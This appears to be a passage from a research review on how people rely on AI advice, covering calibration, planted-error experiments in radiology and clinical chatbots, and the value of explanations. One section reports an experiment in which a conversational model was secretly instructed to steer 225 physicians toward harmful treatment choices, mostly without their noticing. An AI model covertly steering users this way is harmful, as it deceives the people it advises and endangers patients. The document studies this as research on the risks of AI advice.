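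A hospital should be careful about applying this to its own staff. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the doctors in the study were generalists. A hospital would normally send such hard cases to specialists. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. A doctor at the bedside may also notice things that nobody typed into the computer, which would increase the number of cases where only she is right. But where a gap this large exists, a doctor who treats the AI as one input among many and often prefers her own view will probably make the diagnosis worse.

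### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

One way to help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones is to show how confident it is in each. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even perfectly calibrated confidence can leave a rational user unable to make the best decisions.

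They call a decision-maker rational if higher confidence, whether her own or the AI's, never makes her less willing to act. For example, if a doctor would treat a patient when she and the AI are both 70% confident that treatment will help, she would also treat when both are 80% confident. In their proof, they construct situations in which this sensible habit leads to mistakes.

Here is one of those constructions with round numbers. A doctor sees 600 patients in six groups of 100, and each percentage in the table is the share of one group that would benefit from treatment. She should treat whenever benefit is more likely than not.

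| Doctor's own confidence | AI shows 40% | AI shows 50% | AI shows 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | no patients |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 200 patients for whom it shows 50%, 100 would benefit. The doctor's confidence is also informative. Of the patients for whom her confidence is low, 20% would benefit, compared with 50% where it is medium and 60% where it is high.

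The best policy is to treat only the three groups at 80%, which gives 480 right decisions. But when the AI shows 50%, this means treating the patients the doctor is fairly confident about but not the ones she is most confident about. No rational doctor, in the sense above, would do that. The best she can do is treat both of those groups and the rest of her high-confidence patients, which gives 420 right decisions.

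Calibration only means that the AI's figures are right on average. Its 50% is correct on average across the patients who get that figure, but they include groups the doctor could tell apart, whose true chances are 80% and 20%. The doctor can't work out from the AI's figure how to combine it with her own information about the patient.

The theorem shows that infinitely many such situations exist, but not how common they are, and the numbers in the table were deliberately chosen to be perverse. The doctor could also escape the trap if she saw enough outcomes to learn the strange rule, as Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker would. But few doctors get that kind of feedback, and one who did might reasonably take the pattern for a fluke.

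Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in 15,063 real predictions by 471 people, who had judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and strangers' incomes with an AI's help. People tended to raise their own estimates as the AI's figure rose. With the AI's help, they outperformed the AI alone only on the city photographs, the task with the fewest reversals like the one in the table. This is weak evidence, because there were only four tasks and they differ in many other ways, and the researchers themselves urge caution about their conclusions.

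*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) later tested the idea within a single task, a card game with 703 players. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. They then saw an AI's probability of red and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the experimenters biased which cards some players saw, so that in one group players' impressions often conflicted with information the AI's probability left out. After a poor first guess, players in the other two groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in that group.

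Some of that difference might come from the cards, since the groups saw different samples. A fourth group saw the same kind of cards as the worst-off group, but the experimenters had recalibrated the AI's figures separately for each level of the players' confidence. Comparing these two groups is a cleaner test, and the improvement was only about two points. The evidence for this improvement was strong when players' first guess was the best one and weak when it was not.

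Recalibrating in this way would also be awkward in most offices. The tool would need a measure of the reviewer's confidence before showing her a figure, and its makers would need a record of past cases with both her confidence and the right answer. The best figure may also depend on its purpose. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) argues that the display best calibrated to the model is not necessarily the best one for teaching novices to judge probabilities on their own.

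### Influence and agreement

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Under what influence* that researchers should also measure influence, meaning how far a system's output changes the user's mind. The user may switch to a different answer or only become more or less confident. One of their measures divides the number of decisions that changed after the advice by the number of recommendations given.

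The worked example shows how influence differs from agreement. The person and the AI agree on 66 of the 100 cases before the person sees any advice. The sceptical reviewer ends up agreeing with the AI on about 78 cases. An auditor might read this as deference, but the AI's advice changed her answer in only 12 cases.

Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four studies of medical diagnosis from MRI scans, heart traces, X-rays and endoscopy. The studies covered 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence varied widely between studies and was highest for X-rays, with an index of 0.27. In the MRI study, the larger problem was self-anchoring, in which clinicians stick to their own first answer when the AI's is better. The MRI readers scored 6.94 on a measure that compares harmful refusals to switch with helpful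 switches, so they were losing much of the AI's potential benefit.

These results count against the assumption that doctors who agree with an AI must be deferring to it, but they are weaker evidence about tools in daily use. Measuring a change of mind requires a first answer formed without the AI, and a clinician who sees the AI's reading before looking at the scan never forms one. The measure would also miss the influence of a risk score that had shaped a presentence report before the judge read it.

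### When nobody knows the right answer

Calculating R, S and the two kinds of loss requires knowing which answers were right. Researchers know this in a diagnosis experiment, but in hiring, nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done. There may be no correct answer to a question such as which of two strategies a company should adopt.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a way to grade recommendations from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They ask the model to choose between two options, then repeat the question, reword it or swap the order of the options, add details to the situation, and finally move to related situations. A recommendation that changes when they only repeat or reword the question gets no support. If it survives, it gets a higher grade the further it holds up through the later steps.

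A test of this method covered 100 choices and seven models. Independent people agreed more on the recommendations with higher grades, significantly so for six of the models. The method is therefore useful for catching advice that depends on a question's wording, and a reviewer could use it without knowing the answer. But it cannot establish that stable advice is good, because a model that had learned a common prejudice might pass every test, and people who shared the prejudice would agree with it.

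## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

In a laboratory, researchers can choose cases whose answers they already know and plant errors in the advice. Participants then judge some cases with right advice, some with wrong advice and, in the better designs, some with no advice at all. Call their accuracy U when they work alone, G when the advice is right and W when it is wrong. Right advice helps by G − U, and wrong advice does harm by U − W. Many experiments have no unaided readings and report only the gap between right and wrong advice, which adds the two together:

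G − W = (G − U) + (U − W)

Suppose people get 60% of cases right alone, 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. Accuracy is 60 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 40 points lower than when people work alone, and only those 40 points are harm. This calculation assumes that the cases with wrong advice are no harder than the rest, which is reasonable if researchers assign the errors at random, but not if they use the mistakes that real software makes.

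### Radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

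The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by RSNA, the journal's publisher. The last column is an estimate, calculated by applying the two percentages before it to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Number | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Estimate for all 40 |
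| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion from the system would have scored 70%. By this estimate, 22 of the 27 radiologists belonged to groups that averaged less than that, and the very experienced group averaged about half a mammogram in 40 more. The inexperienced radiologists were willing to depart from the system's advice but had little idea when to do so. They rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions and reached the correct category on about a fifth of the mammograms where it was wrong.

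Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these readings with unaided ones, so exactly how much of the gap is due to harm from the wrong advice is unknown. It would be surprising if inexperienced radiologists working alone could grade only a fifth of those 12 images correctly, so the wrong advice probably caused a good part of the gap.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment by Adnan Taib and colleagues in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without one vendor's software. The software missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. Where it missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software. These misses are omission errors, and since the same people read the same images both ways, the entire 32-point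 drop is harm from using the software.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy cases that the software wrongly flagged, the readers' median specificity, the share they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. Hall takes this as a sign that radiologists are reasonably well calibrated about false alarms, which is generous, because they still wrongly flagged about three in five of these cases. But the software doesn't seem to have made them worse, and their low specificity without it shows that people often misread these images too.

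One possible reason for the difference is that a reader can inspect a falsely flagged spot and dismiss it, but has no flag to check when the software misses a cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, makes a similar point about how easily a clinician can check a flagged region. Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes and suggest that they searched less when the software had flagged nothing in the right area. Their eyes settled 0.44 times a second with the software and 0.47 times without it. This change is small compared with the near-halving of sensitivity, so some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because it had no flag.

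False alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak spots that bulge from an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI software. On scans where the software flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

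### Chatbots that advise doctors

Checking a chatbot's diagnosis and the reasons it gives can take a doctor nearly as much thought as working out the diagnosis from scratch. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial of this situation in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources as they wished. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

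Three physicians who did not know which group was which scored the answers. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). For the participating physicians' top choice of diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

Those figures average over all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on the cases where the advice was wrong. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants did so. The loss was therefore probably greater among those who read the wrong advice.

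The training did not make these physicians immune to the chatbot's errors. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it is unknown whether the training helped at all. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it could only compare physicians who used a flawed chatbot with physicians who used an accurate one. Part of the difference may be due to the first group missing out on accurate advice, rather than being harmed by the errors.

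*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026) tested an AI that could argue, whereas Qazi's physicians received fixed recommendations. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues gave 225 physicians from 42 countries a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on real, anonymised cases from neurocritical care, in which all of them had expertise. Each physician worked with the same model in two conditions: in one it was secretly instructed to steer them towards the correct options, and in the other towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

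Physicians made the harmful choice at 2% of the targeted decision points when the model had the helpful instructions and at 49% when it had the harmful ones. They made the correct choice at 83% and 25% of those points, respectively. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision while the model had the harmful instructions, and 141 of those 190 reported nothing unusual about the model. Two suspected that it was steering them.

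The 49% figure is a poor guide to the effect of a chatbot that only makes ordinary mistakes, because such mistakes don't steer a whole conversation toward one goal. It is closer to a worst case, such as a model that someone has tampered with. Still, the participants were specialists working on realistic cases in their own field, and experience did not clearly protect them. Barrit and colleagues concluded that expertise and the authority to decide are not enough to make conversational AI safe in medicine. The claim that AI is only one input among many usually rests on those two things.

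### When the results contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on whether doctors who follow wrong advice learn from what happens to their patients. The experiments included 105 and 118 physicians, all recruited online. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician read the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, each physician rated the drug's effectiveness for both groups from 0 to 100.

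The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so Vinas and colleagues took the difference, 50, as the correct rating for both label groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
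| First experiment: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug far more often to patients with the favourable label, and after 60 patients they still believed that the drug worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

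In the first experiment, the physicians' choices helped hide the AI's mistake. On average they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates above, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered. A physician who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, she would have had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and untreated patients likewise, but on average only three "highly sensitive" patients had gone untreated.

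The physicians let the AI's label guide whom they treated, so the AI influenced the recoveries they then used to judge it. The recoveries would have been independent evidence if the physicians had chosen whom to treat by tossing a coin. Crime-prediction software could influence the evidence about its own accuracy in the same way if a police force sends more patrols wherever the software predicts crime and then uses the number of arrests to judge it.

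This can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment about 21 of 30 patients in each group would have recovered whatever the physicians did. The physicians may have been counting patients who both took the drug and got better. There would have been about 16 of these in one group and 8 in the other. The more often a physician treated the "less sensitive" patients, the more effective she tended to think the drug was for them (a correlation of 0.57). A typical physician left about 25 patients untreated, and about 18 of them would have recovered, so she had evidence that the drug did nothing.

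Vinas and colleagues had no group that worked without labels. Earlier research they cite found that people tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, so the AI probably does not account for all of that illusion. The difference between the two groups of patients is better evidence of the AI's effect, because the groups differed only in their label.

The physicians may not have done anything wrong. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues raise this objection and reply that deference might justify following the labels but does not justify the ratings, which should have reflected the recoveries. Their reply seems right for the second experiment, but in the first, the physicians had so few untreated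 "highly sensitive" patients that they are harder to blame.

### Distrust and acceptance

The physicians in the first experiment also rated the AI's reliability, at an average of 3.65 out of 5. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI was significantly related to how often they gave the drug, which is another sign that people's stated trust in AI is a poor predictor of how much they rely on it.

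*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Its participants were 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians recruited from an online panel. Each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI, which were correct in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it, then learned whether it had been correct and gained or lost ten points.

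Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, so they had some sense of which ones were bad. But they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). A modest drop in trust may not be enough to make a busy nurse reject a recommendation. Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and it was wrong more than half the time. Even so, their trust fell by only about half a point over the whole session, and in one of the two sets of cases it did not detectably fall.

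The participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and about 84% of the correct ones, so they made the right decision in 942 of 1,428 cases, or 66%. That is better than they would have done by accepting every recommendation (48%) or rejecting every one (52%). Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections, which slightly raises the participants' measured accuracy on wrong advice and slightly lowers it on correct advice.

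In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half AI-made, with guidance that supposedly came from either humans or an AI. The guidance was right half the time, so it was no better than guessing, and relying on it could only lower accuracy. Among people given "AI" guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Trust in humans made no difference among those given "human" guidance.

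The evidence is weak for Pearson and colleagues' suggestion that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people. Attitudes to AI and trust in other people are different things, measured with different questionnaires, and AI enthusiasts may differ from other people in ways that affect how well they recognise faces. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, credited to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. In the trust game described earlier, however, people followed advice labelled as coming from an AI much more than the same advice from an expert. The effect of the AI label seems to vary with the task, and wrong advice can do a lot of harm without it.

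### Results that point the other way

The experts in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues seem to have resisted wrong advice better than the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. The pathologists switched to an AI figure worse than their own in only about 7% of all their assisted estimates, including those where the AI's figure was good. The radiologists went wrong on 80% of the wrong suggestions, but that percentage excludes readings where the suggestion was right. As a share of all their test readings, they went wrong after a wrong suggestion about 24% of the time, and they would have made some of those mistakes anyway. Measured this way, their rate was roughly three times the pathologists' rate, not eleven times.

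Experience protected readers in both the mammography and aneurysm experiments, though the mammography experiment had only five very experienced radiologists. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 21 clinicians who judged children's records, some of them with suggestions from diagnostic software. When the software was wrong, trainees got none of the cases right and fully trained clinicians got 67%. But only about half the clinicians saw a wrong suggestion, and they saw just one each, so the comparison rests on roughly ten decisions. The fully trained clinicians scored lower, 56%, when the software was right, which suggests that chance had a large effect on the scores.

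Experience did not clearly protect participants from wrong advice in the experiment by Barrit and colleagues. A radiologist can compare a suggested category with the image, and she gets better at this as she reads more images. A specialist talking to a chatbot may also rely on it to decide which facts and options deserve attention. That might explain the difference between the two experiments, although neither tested this explanation.

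A randomised trial with real patients also found no sign of deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes PreA, a chatbot that assisted with medical consultations. In the trial, a classifier could barely do better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. There was also no significant difference in any of five areas, including diagnosis and treatment plans.

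The researchers call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments, but it is weaker than that because nobody planted errors in those assessments. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion as a physician working alone, copied notes and independent notes would look much the same.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, with half of the physicians given access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and chance could easily explain the difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who ran the trial suggested that participants had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

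That trial fits the average result of the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The physicians in that trial relied too little on a chatbot, while those in Qazi's trial relied on one too much. Both results would follow if physicians often can't tell a chatbot's good advice from its bad advice. They would then reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones, and which problem a researcher found would depend on how many errors the researcher had planted.

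### From planted errors to real tools

Errors are much more common in these experiments than in most tools that people use at work. Sánchez makes this objection to the mammography experiment, where 30% of the test suggestions were wrong. If a share e of a tool's answers are wrong, using it improves accuracy overall when

(1 − e)(G − U) > e(U − W)

With the accuracy figures from the start of this section (60% alone, 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice), the tool helps as long as fewer than a third of its answers are wrong. If 5% are wrong, it raises accuracy to 77%. A tool can therefore make people much less accurate when its advice is wrong and still improve their accuracy a lot overall. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double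 reading.

Sánchez adds that researchers usually design trials large enough to detect a benefit, but seldom a harm. Most of the evidence of harm comes from small studies, but this does not show that the tools are safe.

W may also change when errors become rare. People check less after a long run of successes, so a reviewer whose software is wrong once in a hundred cases may catch a smaller share of its errors than the radiologists did. If W fell to zero in the example, the tool would still raise accuracy to 76%. An organisation could reasonably defend using the tool on those grounds, but not by claiming that its staff would catch the mistakes.

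The planted errors may be unrealistic. Researchers decide how plausible to make them, and people will look more gullible when the errors are subtle than when they are obvious. Real errors also tend to fall on hard cases, as the false alarms in Taib's experiment did. Wrong advice reduces accuracy less on these cases because people would more often have been wrong anyway.

Most of these experiments posed no risk to a patient, and it is unclear which way that biases the results. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to check the AI's answer. But she may have less time than Qazi's physicians, who had over 12 minutes for each case, and her manager may ask about overrides. She can usually also examine the patient or order another test. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their physicians had none of the medical history, other diagnoses or record of the illness that a real clinician would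 consult.

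## Experiments on explanations

Designers add explanations to decision-support tools partly because they hope users who see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when those reasons are bad. There are five main kinds of explanation.

| Kind | What a doctor might see beside a diagnosis of pneumonia |
| --- | --- |
| Highlighted features | "Fever" and "low oxygen" marked as the facts that counted most |
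| Image heat map | A chest X-ray with bright colours over part of the left lung |
| Similar examples | X-rays of earlier patients who had pneumonia |
| Written reasons | A paragraph arguing for pneumonia over heart failure |
| Cited evidence | The laboratory result on which the diagnosis rests |

Software can produce highlights by hiding or altering parts of the input and measuring how much the output changes. Written reasons usually come from a language model, and they may not match how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect how the model works, from plausible ones, which make sense to people, and useful ones, which help people reach their goals. A plausible explanation that isn't faithful can make a wrong answer more convincing.

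### Explanations that persuade

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was usually much better at the task than the participants. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. The explanations could have raised scores just by making people accept more of the AI's answers.

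Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions.

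On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining the answer. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's top-ranked answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

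When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. Their broader conclusion, that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is right, fits the results of the other two tasks better.

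The study also tested explanations that gave reasons for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence in its first was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the designers had hoped, but they still had to find the right answer, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Of these, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without (The Hospitalist). Each read nine short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Two of the cases came without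 AI, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

A standard model with image-based explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over that baseline. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that explanations did not mitigate the harm. According to *An Exploratory Study*, a later paper on AI and urological images, the researchers had biased the model against elderly and obese patients, among others. If explanations expose bad reasoning, they should have helped here, because a patient's age or weight is a poor basis for choosing between these diagnoses. The experiment may have been too small to detect a slight benefit, but a dependable safeguard should have had a measurable effect.

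Explanations may add little even when the AI is useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase could be due to chance. Because the neurosurgeons all followed this order, some of the improvement may have come from rereading the scans.

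Studies that include only correct advice can't establish whether an explanation protects people from following wrong advice, because an explanation that persuaded everyone to accept all advice would produce perfect accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its researchers acknowledge that they used only cases in which the advice was right.

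### Checking as a cost

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that the discouraging results came from testing explanations that took almost as much effort to check as the task took to do. They think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. Many people will therefore sensibly skip checking an explanation if it takes as much work as solving the problem.

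They set out the idea in words, but a small calculation makes it easier to see what follows. Suppose a right answer is worth V to the user, solving the problem alone costs s in effort, checking the explanation costs c, and the AI is right with probability p. If solving and checking never fail, and a user who finds an error then solves the problem herself, her three options are worth:

- Accept the answer: pV
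- Solve the problem alone: V − s
- Check the explanation first: V − c − (1 − p)s

Checking is better than accepting when c < (1 − p)(V − s), and better than solving alone when c < ps.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit from four options, and a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some participants saw only the suggestion, some also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and some saw the path written as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

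The table shows the values of the three options, using invented figures for effort. A right answer is worth 100 points unless the table gives another value, and the AI is right 80% of the time except in the last row. Solving an easy maze takes 5 points of effort, and solving a hard one takes 60. Checking a drawn path takes 5 points, and checking a written one takes 40.

| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check first |
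| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy maze, drawn path | 80 | 95 | 94 |
| Hard maze, no path | 80 | 40 | no explanation to check |
| Hard maze, written path | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| Hard maze, drawn path | 80 | 40 | 83 |
| Hard maze, no path, right answer worth 400 | 320 | 340 | no explanation to check |
| Hard maze, drawn path, AI right 95% of the time | 95 | 40 | 92 |

The experiments, which had 731 participants in total, largely fit this pattern. In easy mazes, drawing the path made no difference to over-reliance, since people could solve the maze themselves. Contrary to prediction, it also made no detectable difference in mazes of medium difficulty. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, the drawn path reduced over-reliance, while the written path was no better than no explanation. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In a final experiment,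 people gave up more pay for a drawn path when the maze was harder, and more for a drawn path than for a written one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test the case in the last row of the table, but it matters for tools in daily use. When the AI is right 95% of the time, even an easy check takes more effort than it is worth to the user. Making a tool more accurate can therefore lead users to skip a good explanation. The calculation also includes only the check's value to the user, which may be much smaller than its value to the patient or defendant whose case she is deciding.

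In one exploratory test, the drawn path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. This is weak evidence, because only 15 people saw this version and each was shown about three wrong answers. The highlighting is also hard to copy outside a maze. Software that can recognise an illegal step and colour it blue could reject the answer without a person looking at it.

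### Whether the user can verify the answer

Fok and Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, later proposed a stricter condition in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. On this view, faithfulness matters much less for a single decision. A path through a maze is useful even if the software found the exit by some other method, because anyone can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall.

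A heat map on a chest X-ray hardly makes the AI's diagnosis easier to check. If the AI diagnoses pneumonia and colours an area of the left lung, the doctor learns which part of the image affected the output most. She still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia, fluid or something harmless, which is most of the original task.

A heat map can still expose a gross error. If it highlights an artefact outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But Fok and Weld point out that the diagnosis may be right even when the explanation is wrong, so the doctor still has to work out the diagnosis from scratch. They argue that the AI more often makes a bad decision for a credible reason, in which case the explanation looks fine.

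The same style of explanation can help users check an AI's answer on one task but not on another. If an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, it might answer "Ulm" and highlight a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, which is enough for the user to verify the answer. If it is asked whether a film review is positive, it might highlight a line praising the special effects. But the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, and the user can find that out only by reading the rest of the review.

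When people can verify answers, even a poor AI can help them. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels 80% of images correctly working with an AI that labels only 10% correctly. If she can always tell from the explanation when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and labels the rest herself, for an accuracy of

10% + (0.8 × 90%) = 82%

Without verifiable explanations, she would do best to ignore this AI altogether.

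In support of their theory, Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier comparisons, some of them from the same paper. In five, the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendations, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendations had the same effect without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations as verifiable or not after the results were known. The classification required some judgment, since written reasons appear in both groups.

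The condition that an explanation must let users verify the AI's answer is hardest to meet for predictions about people. No explanation of a COMPAS score could let a judge verify that a defendant will reoffend, because the event has not happened and may depend on chance. An explanation that listed the arrests behind the score could still help, because the defendant could point out that one of them was somebody else's. That would catch an error in the record, but not a mistake in the formula or a prediction that was based on accurate facts and proved wrong by chance.

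### Transparency and step-by-step reasoning

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on why explanations might backfire, published in *Decision Support Systems* as *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI's estimate up or down. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input so that it was right only half the time.

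On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 0.995 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.600 times, so the advice lowered their scores by about 0.4 correct answers out of 12. Participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and those who held either of these views more strongly tended to switch from right to wrong more often. After the researchers controlled for both views, participants who found the AI more transparent tended to make fewer of these switches. The researchers call this a paradox because transparency seems both to help people notice errors and to make them more willing to defer to the AI.

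The evidence for the paradox is weaker than it first appears. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they only measured how transparent people felt the AI was. People answered the questions about transparency, trust and responsibility after finishing the task, so following the AI may have led them to describe it more favourably. The randomised comparison is more informative. It found a correlation of only 0.105 between seeing explanations and making harmful switches, which chance could easily produce with 200 people. The experiment is better evidence that trust and deference are correlated than that explanations caused either.

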